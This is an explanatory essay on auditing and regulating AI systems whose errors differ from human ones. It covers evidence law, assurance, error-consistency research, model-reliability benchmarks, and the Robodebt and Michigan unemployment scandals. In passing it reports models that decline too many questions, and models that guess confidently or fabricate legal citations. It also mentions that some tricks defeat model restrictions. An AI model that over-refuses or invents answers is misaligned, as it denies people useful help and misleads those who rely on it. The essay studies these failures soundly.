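# Governing AI systems that err differently from people: audit, assurance and regulation of algorithms

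## Why does it matter for governance what kind of mistakes a machine makes?

An algorithmic system consists of software that makes or shapes decisions, together with the people and procedures around it. The software may be learned from data or written as rules. Employers use such systems to rank applicants, welfare offices to assess claims, lenders to score borrowers and carmakers to steer cars. Many of these systems now contain a general AI model, which can answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field. Governing them means deciding who must check them, what standards they must meet, and who is responsible when they go wrong. They all make mistakes, as did the people who did the same work before, but courts, hospitals and public offices have had a long time to build ways of catching human mistakes.

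Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that many existing checks on human error will not carry over to AI systems. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, and appeal courts correct the errors of trial courts. People developed these checks around the errors that people make, so the checks may miss the different errors that AI systems make.

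Nobody can recheck everything, so a check relies on some regularity in the errors it is meant to catch. Schneier and Sanders say that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, increase with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A supervisor who knows this checks a trainee's hard cases, the work done at the end of a shift, and the answers that began with "I'm not sure". Without those regularities, the same hours of checking find fewer errors. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who miskeys a figure in one account will seldom miskey the matching figure in the other, so the books fail to balance and someone looks for the mistake. If one program misreads an invoice and writes both entries, the books balance despite the wrong figure.

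Schneier and Sanders were describing the language models of early 2025, which in their account erred at seemingly random points and with no less confidence than when they were right. How far that holds depends on the evidence on error patterns. They concede that models, like people answering opinion polls, change their answers when a question is reworded, and that some of the tricks that defeat a model's restrictions are ones con artists use on people. Where a machine errs as people do, the old checks still work, so the case for new ones has to be settled system by system.

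The best-documented case is the courtroom, because lawyers have written down what each safeguard is for. Roth explains in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive, and that the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination exist to expose those failings. A machine does not forget and has no dishonest character, but it can produce a falsehood because of how someone programmed it, give an imprecise output, or analyse an event wrongly. Roth calls these "black box dangers".

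Roth describes the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom US officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003 and who maintained that he had been on the Mexican side. The evidence against him included a Google Earth map with a labelled tack north of the border. The appeals court accepted that the tack would have been "classic hearsay", an out-of-court assertion offered as true, if a person had placed it by hand. Because the program had placed it, the judges treated it as closer to physical evidence and rejected his objection.

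The US judiciary has been trying to close this gap, without much success. Its Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) observed that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee had drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine output that reaches the court without an expert, such as through a technician who merely "pressed the button". Public comments were mixed. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, added a presumption that an expert must explain the system, and held the rule back for further study. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are now moving slowly toward shelving the project.

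The gap may be narrower than the drafting suggests. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), thinks the American rules are mostly adequate, since experts must already show that any AI tool they rely on is reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

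The old safeguards never fit people perfectly either. Roth points out in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that cross-examination often fails to test even human witnesses, such as eyewitnesses making an identification. This weakens the view that the safeguards worked well until machines arrived. Even so, a check that relies on questioning a witness cannot test a machine, because a machine cannot take the stand.

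### Frequency, severity and pattern

Anyone responsible for a system may care about how often it errs, how serious each error is, and what pattern the errors follow. The pattern includes which cases the errors affect, whether they occur together, and whether any warning comes with them.

Legislators have mostly written about the frequency and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). An earlier text of the Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, also defined "significant risk", which took into account whether a harm could affect one individual, many people or a particular group. The final list of definitions omits that term but includes a similar idea for the most capable general models, "systemic risk", which covers harm that can spread at scale through the products other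 companies build on them.

An invented example, in which frequency and severity are held constant, shows what the two-part definition leaves out. A benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 300 of them, and each wrong refusal costs the claimant the same sum. If caseworkers decide the claims, the 300 errors are scattered slips, most common in long files and late in the day. If a program decides them, all 300 errors fall on people who are paid every four weeks, because the program mistakes two paydays in one calendar month for a rise in income.

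Safeguards work differently in the two offices. A second caseworker who misses errors at the same 3% rate, independently of the first caseworker, leaves about 9 of the 300 uncorrected, while a second run of the program leaves all 300. Rereading the longest files finds many errors in the first office and perhaps none in the second. But a single successful appeal against the program can expose every one of its errors if somebody asks why the claimant won, and one correction to the code then ends them, which no single correction can do for the errors of tired caseworkers. The first office therefore needs second readers and shorter shifts, while the second needs someone to compare refusals across groups of claimants and a rule that every successful appeal starts a search for similar cases.

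It also matters whether a system warns people of its mistakes. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) compares two systems that are each right 91% of the time, and judges the one that flags its errors before they take effect more trustworthy for an institution than the one that gives no warning. In the paper's test, the proposed system sent its wrong decisions to a human reviewer, while two comparison systems made five and six errors that took effect with no signal. Those counts are very small, and the paper assumes that a reviewer who saw the flag would have found the fault, which a flag does not guarantee.

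It can be an advantage for a machine to make different errors from people. People in dangerous workplaces mostly fail by omission, through fatigue or habit, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an imperfect AI adviser still makes such a workplace safer as long as its errors are largely unrelated to theirs. Suppose a technician misses one hazard in ten, the software misses one in five, and their misses are independent. Both will then miss the same hazard one time in fifty. But if the technician stops looking and accepts whatever the software reports, the pair misses one in five, which is worse than the technician alone. The paper identifies this uncritical deference as the most dangerous condition. So when machines err differently from people, some safeguards fail, but an independent second check becomes more valuable.

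Knowing the pattern of a system's errors also determines whether people have time to check its work. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, describes cases that would once have had a single dashboard-camera video and now have twelve streams of footage. Software that reviews the footage may miss the detail that decides the case, but a full check means watching the hours of video that lawyers used the software to avoid. The study concludes that the useful question is which errors a defender can tolerate, in what circumstances, and how to control them. A lawyer who knew that the software failed mainly on blurred night footage could check the night footage, but one who knew only its error rate would have to watch everything or risk missing that detail.

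*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) extends the discussion from single decisions to whole institutions. It argues that safety-critical fields stay safe because they preserve ways for people to report, contest and recover from mistakes, and that a modest error rate becomes dangerous when a new system weakens those protections. The paper is a perspective and does not measure this effect, but it recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or degrades the institution's capacity to correct errors.

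### Audit, assurance and regulation

Regulation sets legally binding rules about what the people who build or use a system must do, avoid or disclose. An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria, ending in a report. Assurance is the whole process of giving others justified confidence in a system, and it may include an audit. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and divides the process into measuring, evaluating and communicating. An audit can lack the last step. A report that a company keeps to itself may improve the product, but it gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

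*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and "assurance" for those tests plus an examination of the process behind them, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Other researchers use "audit" for all of this. "Conformity assessment", a narrower term from product law, means checking, before a product goes on sale, that it meets legal requirements.

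The three activities depend on one another and on a standard. According to UK government guidance, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that auditing complements regulation without replacing it, and that companies need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. Yet the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, says it remains unclear exactly what standards AI systems, and those assuring them, should meet. The standard also determines whether anyone checks for patterns in the errors. If the rule only capped wrong refusals at 3%, a competent audit would pass the benefits program.

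Duties can fall on the developer, which builds a system, or on the deployer, which uses it on real cases. (The AI Act's word for the developer is "provider", which also covers a company that has a system built and sells it under its own name.) The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) gives the example of an employer who buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool. The employer needs to trust the tool, and so do the applicants, who had no say in buying it. The developer knows what data went into the tool, while the employer knows who applies and what happens to applicants with low scores. An error can come from the developer, the employer, or a mismatch between the tool and its use, as when a tool built for one country's CVs is used on another's. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI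 models, often use those models themselves.

Who audits a system matters as much as who owes the duty. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a contract at stake, such as a public agency testing face-recognition software it plans to buy. In a third-party audit, the examiner neither built nor uses the system.

Papers apply these labels differently when a developer pays for its own audit. Suppose a developer hires a consultancy to test its hiring tool. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls that a second-party audit, because the developer is the client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for those the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators and journalists. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) follow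 the older convention, under which a hired body can be a third party if it is ostensibly independent. One of their examples is the non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. They acknowledge the confusion and advise looking past the label to who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standards apply, and what must happen after the report.

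### Where the debate came from

AI governance draws on several older practices. In the United States, fair-housing investigators sent pairs of testers who differed only in race to ask about the same homes, and researchers later sent employers matched CVs under different names. Both methods worked from outside, without access to anyone's files, and looked for patterns across cases that no single refusal could reveal. Financial auditors worked from inside, with access to the books and professional standards to follow, but the client usually paid them, which was awkward. Product safety law added checks before sale, and Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, describes the EU's AI Act as product safety legislation at heart.

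In the 2010s academics, journalists and campaigners began auditing software from the outside. The Gender Shades audit compared how well commercial face-analysis products worked on people of different sex and skin colour. Raji and colleagues recount that before this audit, the US government's regular tests of face recognition measured how often errors occurred but not how error rates differed between demographic groups. When the testers did measure those differences, they found that the software misidentified white men least, and that its error rate for Asian and African American people could be as much as 100 times higher.

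General AI models also made auditing harder in the 2020s, because a model that can attempt almost any task has no single error rate to check. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers decide what is safe.

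## In what ways do machine errors differ from human errors?

The claim that machines err differently from people combines several smaller claims, some better supported than others. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* illustrates scattered errors with a hypothetical language model that is as likely to state that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that models sometimes fail on questions people find simple. For example, a model trained on a text calling Olaf Scholz the ninth Chancellor of Germany could not always identify the ninth Chancellor when asked.

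### Error consistency

Two decision-makers can be equally accurate and still err on entirely different cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows how much two decision-makers err on the same cases beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to a questionnaire.

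The calculation starts by counting how often the two deciders agree, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate deciders agree on most cases by luck, so the next step is to work out how much agreement to expect if their errors had nothing to do with each other:

expected agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

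Suppose two deciders are each right 90% of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 95% of cases, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means they always err on the same cases, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

If two decision-makers each make 100 errors in the same 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, they would share about 10, so each could catch about 90 of the other's errors. If their kappa, which measures how much their errors coincide beyond chance, is 0.72, they would share about 75, and each could catch only about 25. Kappa therefore gives a rough idea of how many errors a second opinion could catch.

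Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks. On ordinary photographs, both were right about 96% of the time. Their errors differed on altered images, such as pictures that gave one object's shape another object's texture. On those, agreement in errors (kappa) averaged 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network, which is barely above chance. Newer networks had come no closer to people, since AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08. The networks' errors resembled one another, and on line drawings two networks of quite different design reached 0.79.

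The errors of later vision models overlap more with people's. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models trained on images from across the web and found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of model and found that vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, erred most like people. But no model came near the agreement between two people about which images were hard. Models came closer to people in their choice of wrong label. When a person and a model both misread a moderately distorted image, several models chose the same wrong label almost as often as a second person did. Chart reading showed a similar gap. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), every model's errors fell far short of human consistency on all six tests.

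A model's errors may also resemble those of people working under worse conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked people 960 questions about images, letting some only glimpse the picture and telling others in advance what to look for. SigLIP, a model that processes the image before it receives the question, made errors most like those of the people who only glimpsed the picture. It disagreed with them on about 370 items, compared with about 430 expected by chance.

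A low kappa between a person and a machine does not always mean that the machine's errors are strange, because people also differ from one another. Among the ten observers in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), kappa for a pair ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.49. Differences in accuracy also lower kappa, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concluded that these differences explain at least part of the low human–machine figures from 2020.

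The problem grows as models improve. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a person is right 90% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and the person also gets every case the model misses wrong, their kappa is still only 0.31. For the best current models, looking directly at which cases they get wrong is more informative than kappa.

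### Are machine errors scattered, and do they fall on easy cases?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen current models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the tasks and kept only those that at least three of four human raters had solved and that at least one of a panel of models from earlier in 2026 had failed. Because of the second condition, the results cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use.

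The human raters, each working alone without a calculator or other tools, got 91% of the original tasks right. Twelve of the eighteen models did better than that across the full set on a single attempt, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 98%.

About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The models' accuracy fell from 98% in mathematics to 83% in vision. People, tested on a larger set of candidate tasks, did worst in mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and best in vision (84%). Because the two groups' scores come from different sets of tasks, only the order of difficulty is comparable. Across nineteen types of task, that order was largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

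Within a topic, a model's errors are harder to predict. Kelly and colleagues wrote four closely related versions of each task, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A person who cannot do one version will probably struggle with the others, but a model's failure on one version only weakly predicted failure on the rest. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake on any of the four versions, it usually did so on just one and solved the other three on every attempt. A supervisor who knows that a model is weak at vision can therefore send its visual work for checking, but cannot easily guess which pictures it has misread.

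How easy people find a task is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. The models were right on 89% of the tasks that all four raters had solved and on 93% of those that only three had solved. Some failures look absurd to a person. In 8% of wrong answers, a detail of the question had been changed, and the model solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Smaller models sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

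How errors cluster also depends on how developers set a model up. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes a digit-recall test in which people who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. In one set-up, models did so 56% of the time, because they tended to reproduce the whole sequence with a digit or two changed in the middle. In another, they did so 94% of the time, because they often cut the sequence short. A check designed for human copying errors would not suit the models in either set-up.

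### Does the answer change when the question does?

To test reliability, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four versions of a task four times. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was right on 91% of single attempts but would get all sixteen right on an estimated 63% of tasks. The corresponding figures were 69% and 19% for the weakest model, and 98% and 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

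A model's score is bound to fall somewhat when it must succeed sixteen times in a row. If Claude Opus 5.5 had failed at random on 9% of attempts, it would have succeeded all sixteen times only about 23% of the time. It reached 63% because its failures were concentrated on particular versions. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from versions a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from versions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

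Other tests have found that models repeat their errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on pictures of tangled coloured paths. Each model largely succeeded and failed on the same pictures from run to run, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.96. When two runs of a model failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, although a very large number of wrong sequences were possible.

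This limits one remedy recommended in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, which is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers. Repeating a question in the same words can expose an intermittent error, but a persistent error will recur each time. Varying the wording is more likely to expose a persistent error, since a model that fails one version of a task often solves the others.

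None of this shows that people are more consistent. The human raters in *Humanity's First Exam* each answered a task once, in one version, so nobody knows how many would have got sixteen in a row right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday fill-in-the-blank problems, and found that changing a single word, or putting the same problem in a different setting, could change the answers of both. The two groups also tended to make mistakes on the same items. Sensitivity to wording therefore does not distinguish machines from people very well, though it is still a weakness in a machine that decides people's cases.

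### Confidence and guessing

*CogBattery* (2026), which gave language models thirteen kinds of psychological test, found that the models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. When asked to bet on their answers, most models placed the same bet every time. But the probabilities the models computed for their words distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence did.

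*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites a tracker that, by April 2026, had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated legal citations. Most involved people without a lawyer, but the list also included 509 attorneys and 16 judges.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), consists of factual questions from many fields, and the model has no search tool. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. If a model fails to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means 236 wrong answers and a rate of 4% means 16.

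Those are the highest and lowest rates the firm reported for four leading models in October and November 2026. The table shows them alongside the same models' results on *Humanity's First Exam*.

| Model | Guessing rate, Artificial Analysis | Right on one attempt, Kelly and colleagues | Right on all sixteen attempts, Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 98% | 92% |
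| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 96% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 94% | 77% |

Guessing rates vary fifteen-fold among models of the same generation, which suggests that guessing depends on how developers design and train a model rather than being inherent in the technology. Changes between versions also suggest this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed at a rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Among older and smaller models, *KGHaluBench* (2026) found two that each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but one gave false descriptions 30% of the time and the other 59%, because the first declined to answer more often.

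Models can also decline too often. In the same test, three models declined about half of all questions or more, which would make them of little use to most people. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and found that the models best at saying so also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Models made something up 33% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but went wrong only 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. So a deployer can sometimes reduce false answers by having the system ask first whether the thing exists.

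A model that avoids guessing on factual questions may still fail to flag other kinds of mistake. Google's two models guessed least on the factual questions, yet when Google's models failed a task in *Humanity's First Exam*, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative only 14% of the time, compared with 39% for Anthropic's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the 39% may only reflect a habit of hedging. A benefits office would need to know whether a model's doubt predicts error on the claims it handles, which a test of general knowledge cannot show.

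People invent answers too. When one task asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human raters gave a real treaty as their answer.

### Can people predict where a model will fail?

Users could manage even a model that gives no warning of its mistakes if they could foresee them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

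People's expectations were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Someone who saw a model give a wrong answer about chemistry, for example, would probably lower their expectations for a question about metabolism. People also thought a model much less likely to answer a hard question correctly after it had failed a simple one. These inferences are sensible when applied to a person, since someone who fails an easy question will rarely manage a harder one.

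Assumptions about which abilities go together in people can mislead when applied to a machine. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while a user of the first model sticks to arithmetic. The more capable model then makes more mistakes in use.

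The researchers looked for this effect in eight models of the time by comparing each model's answers with the expectations people would probably have formed. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight for users willing to rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than not, but worst for users who insisted on 99% confidence. The margin at 99% was small (a score of 0.379, against 0.392 for the best), the human expectations were themselves estimates, and all eight models are now far behind the leading ones. The study's lasting contribution is the mechanism it describes, in which impressive answers lead people to rely on a model for things it cannot do.

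Later results suggest that people can predict where models will err better in some fields than in others. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to forecast the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, but they did better on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, models were no less likely to fail on the tasks that all the human raters got right. This may be because experiments are hard to forecast for reasons that affect both people and models, such as missing information, whereas people read cluttered pictures easily thanks to visual abilities that models lack. If so, an expert's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where a model needs checking in tasks like forecasting experiments, but a poor one in tasks like reading pictures.

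### Errors that machines share with people

Many machine errors look like human errors on close examination. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They analysed wrong answers from more than 1,700 people and two openly available language models, one of them run at three levels of effort. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program that would produce it, starting from a program for the correct rule and changing a few lines.

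The method reproduced roughly half of the wrong answers, and in that half, people and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to use a rule that was too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to apply the right operation to the wrong feature. One puzzle required the solver to colour the least common shape red, but many people coloured the shape on the right, which happened to work in the first two examples. This kind of mistake accounted for 45% of the human errors the method reproduced and 43% to 64% of the models'.

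People and models still failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. *CogBattery* found something similar across its psychological tests, where models often shifted in the same direction as people but made different errors. Studies of the subject may seem to contradict each other because some compare the kinds of mistakes people and models make, which are often similar, while others compare which cases they get wrong, which differ.

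Some of the resemblance between machine and human errors comes from training on human writing. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* suggests that models may share the human tendency to give the first answer that comes to mind, since they guess familiar place names even when asked about obscure places. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models gave the plurals of invented words. People and older models both turned "sungus" into "sungi", but only the people made typing errors.

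Models, like people, absorb prejudice. Research cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* found that language models recommended harsher sentences, including the death penalty, for speakers of African American English. A public defender who uses such a model to transcribe or summarise a client's phone calls could bring that prejudice into the defence. The paired tests that investigators used to detect prejudice in landlords and employers can also reveal it in a model.

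### Which differences are shrinking

The kinds of mistakes machines make seem to become more like people's as models improve. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 on model set-ups that were less accurate than people, but only 0.57 to 0.63 on those that were more accurate, which was not reliably better than chance. The comparison covers just two models and 56 puzzles, and neither model is among today's strongest.

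Inconsistency is also declining, though at different speeds in different kinds of work. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer before answering, the share of mathematical and rule-following sets on which it got all sixteen answers right rose from 55% to 98%. On vision sets, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. Newer models have made more progress on vision. GPT-6 Astra, current in September 2026, got all sixteen answers right on 74% of the vision sets, and GPT-6.2 Astra, current in November, did so on 90%. It would therefore be risky to build a permanent safeguard that relies on vision errors such as miscounting coffee mugs.

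The best-supported difference is that people and machines fail on different cases. This was found in image recognition, chart reading, grid puzzles and simple everyday tasks, and it held for models released six years apart. There were exceptions, such as the everyday reasoning problems that both got wrong, and the evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests, with little from hiring or benefits decisions. Current models have clear weak areas, but it is hard to predict which cases within those areas they will get wrong. Recent evidence gives little support to the claim that machine errors are scattered evenly across topics.

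Unwarranted confidence does not disappear as models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable of the eighteen models in *Humanity's First Exam* but had the highest guessing rate of the four in the table. A deployer who needs a system that declines to answer rather than guess has to test for that separately, on the kind of cases the system will handle.

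## What happens when one mistake is repeated across thousands of decisions?

In the earlier example of a benefits office with 10,000 cases a year, the program's errors all fell on one group of claimants. Such a program can make fewer errors than the staff it replaces. If caseworkers err independently on 5% of cases, they make about 500 errors a year. A program that misjudges everyone in a subgroup of 3% of claimants, but nobody else, makes 300. An office that only counted errors would prefer the program, despite its 100% error rate for that subgroup.

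The gap widens over time. If the office reassesses everyone each year, the chance that independent caseworkers get the same person wrong three years running is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. That is about one claimant in the whole office, compared with 300 under the program.

Caseworkers are never fully independent of one another, because they share manuals, targets and prejudices, and a bad instruction from head office can lead them all to make the same mistake. But some will misread the instruction, question it or quietly ignore it, whereas a program applies it to everyone. Benefits scandals in Australia and Michigan both began with a bad instruction.

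### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A royal commission reported on the system in 2023, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes its description of the method. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only what employers had reported for the year. The system compared the employers' figures with what people had declared, and anyone whose figures differed had to explain the discrepancy online. If they gave no adequate explanation, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the job. The department treated any fortnight in which this average exceeded the permitted income as an overpayment and sought to recover the money.

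Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady salary, but it can be wrong for someone whose income varies. A student might earn A$13,000 over thirteen fortnights, then have no work for the next thirteen and claim benefits. If the employer's return gives the whole year as the period of employment, the system attributes A$500 of income to every fortnight, and may demand repayment of benefits the student was entitled to. The commission's expert witness wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that the method was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

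The Robodebt scheme began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. Debts based solely on averaging continued from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, according to an outline of the commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion. After the repayments and other costs, the scheme lost about A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

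Officials had strong evidence against the method from the start. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. That year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

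Appeals did not stop the scheme, although many people won them. To contest a debt, people had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, and nobody had warned them to keep the records. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and in 114 it accepted averaging. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

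The department did not appeal against Carney's ruling, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have brought the legal question into the open. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but officials at the Department of Social Services concealed critical information and told his office that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then quoted his report to defend the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department records that the commission concluded Robodebt was a "massive systemic failure", on which individual review "could make no impression".

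### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which Michigan opened to people claiming unemployment insurance in October 2013, used much the same arithmetic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a lawsuit brought by claimants, MiDAS spread a quarter's income evenly over its weeks, even when someone had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. It flagged a mismatch as possible misrepresentation and sent the claimant a questionnaire to answer within ten days.

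The system's branching rules then turned the mismatch into a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The software could then issue the notice and start collecting the money. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a court document on Justia, notes that staff could carry out some of these steps themselves, and that fraud requires an overpayment caused by intent. An unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of intent, since the claimant may have moved.

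Michigan stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers fraud allegations against 49,910 people. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator, or about 70% overall. The often-quoted figure of 93%, which appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an early review of only some of the cases.

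A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency maintained that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Its earlier progress report on the cases involving staff, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they cover different sets of cases, so it remains unclear how many people had been overpaid.

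Few people appealed, and appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that when people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time. Appeals therefore helped most of the few people who used them, but the system kept making the same errors.

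### What the officials did wrong

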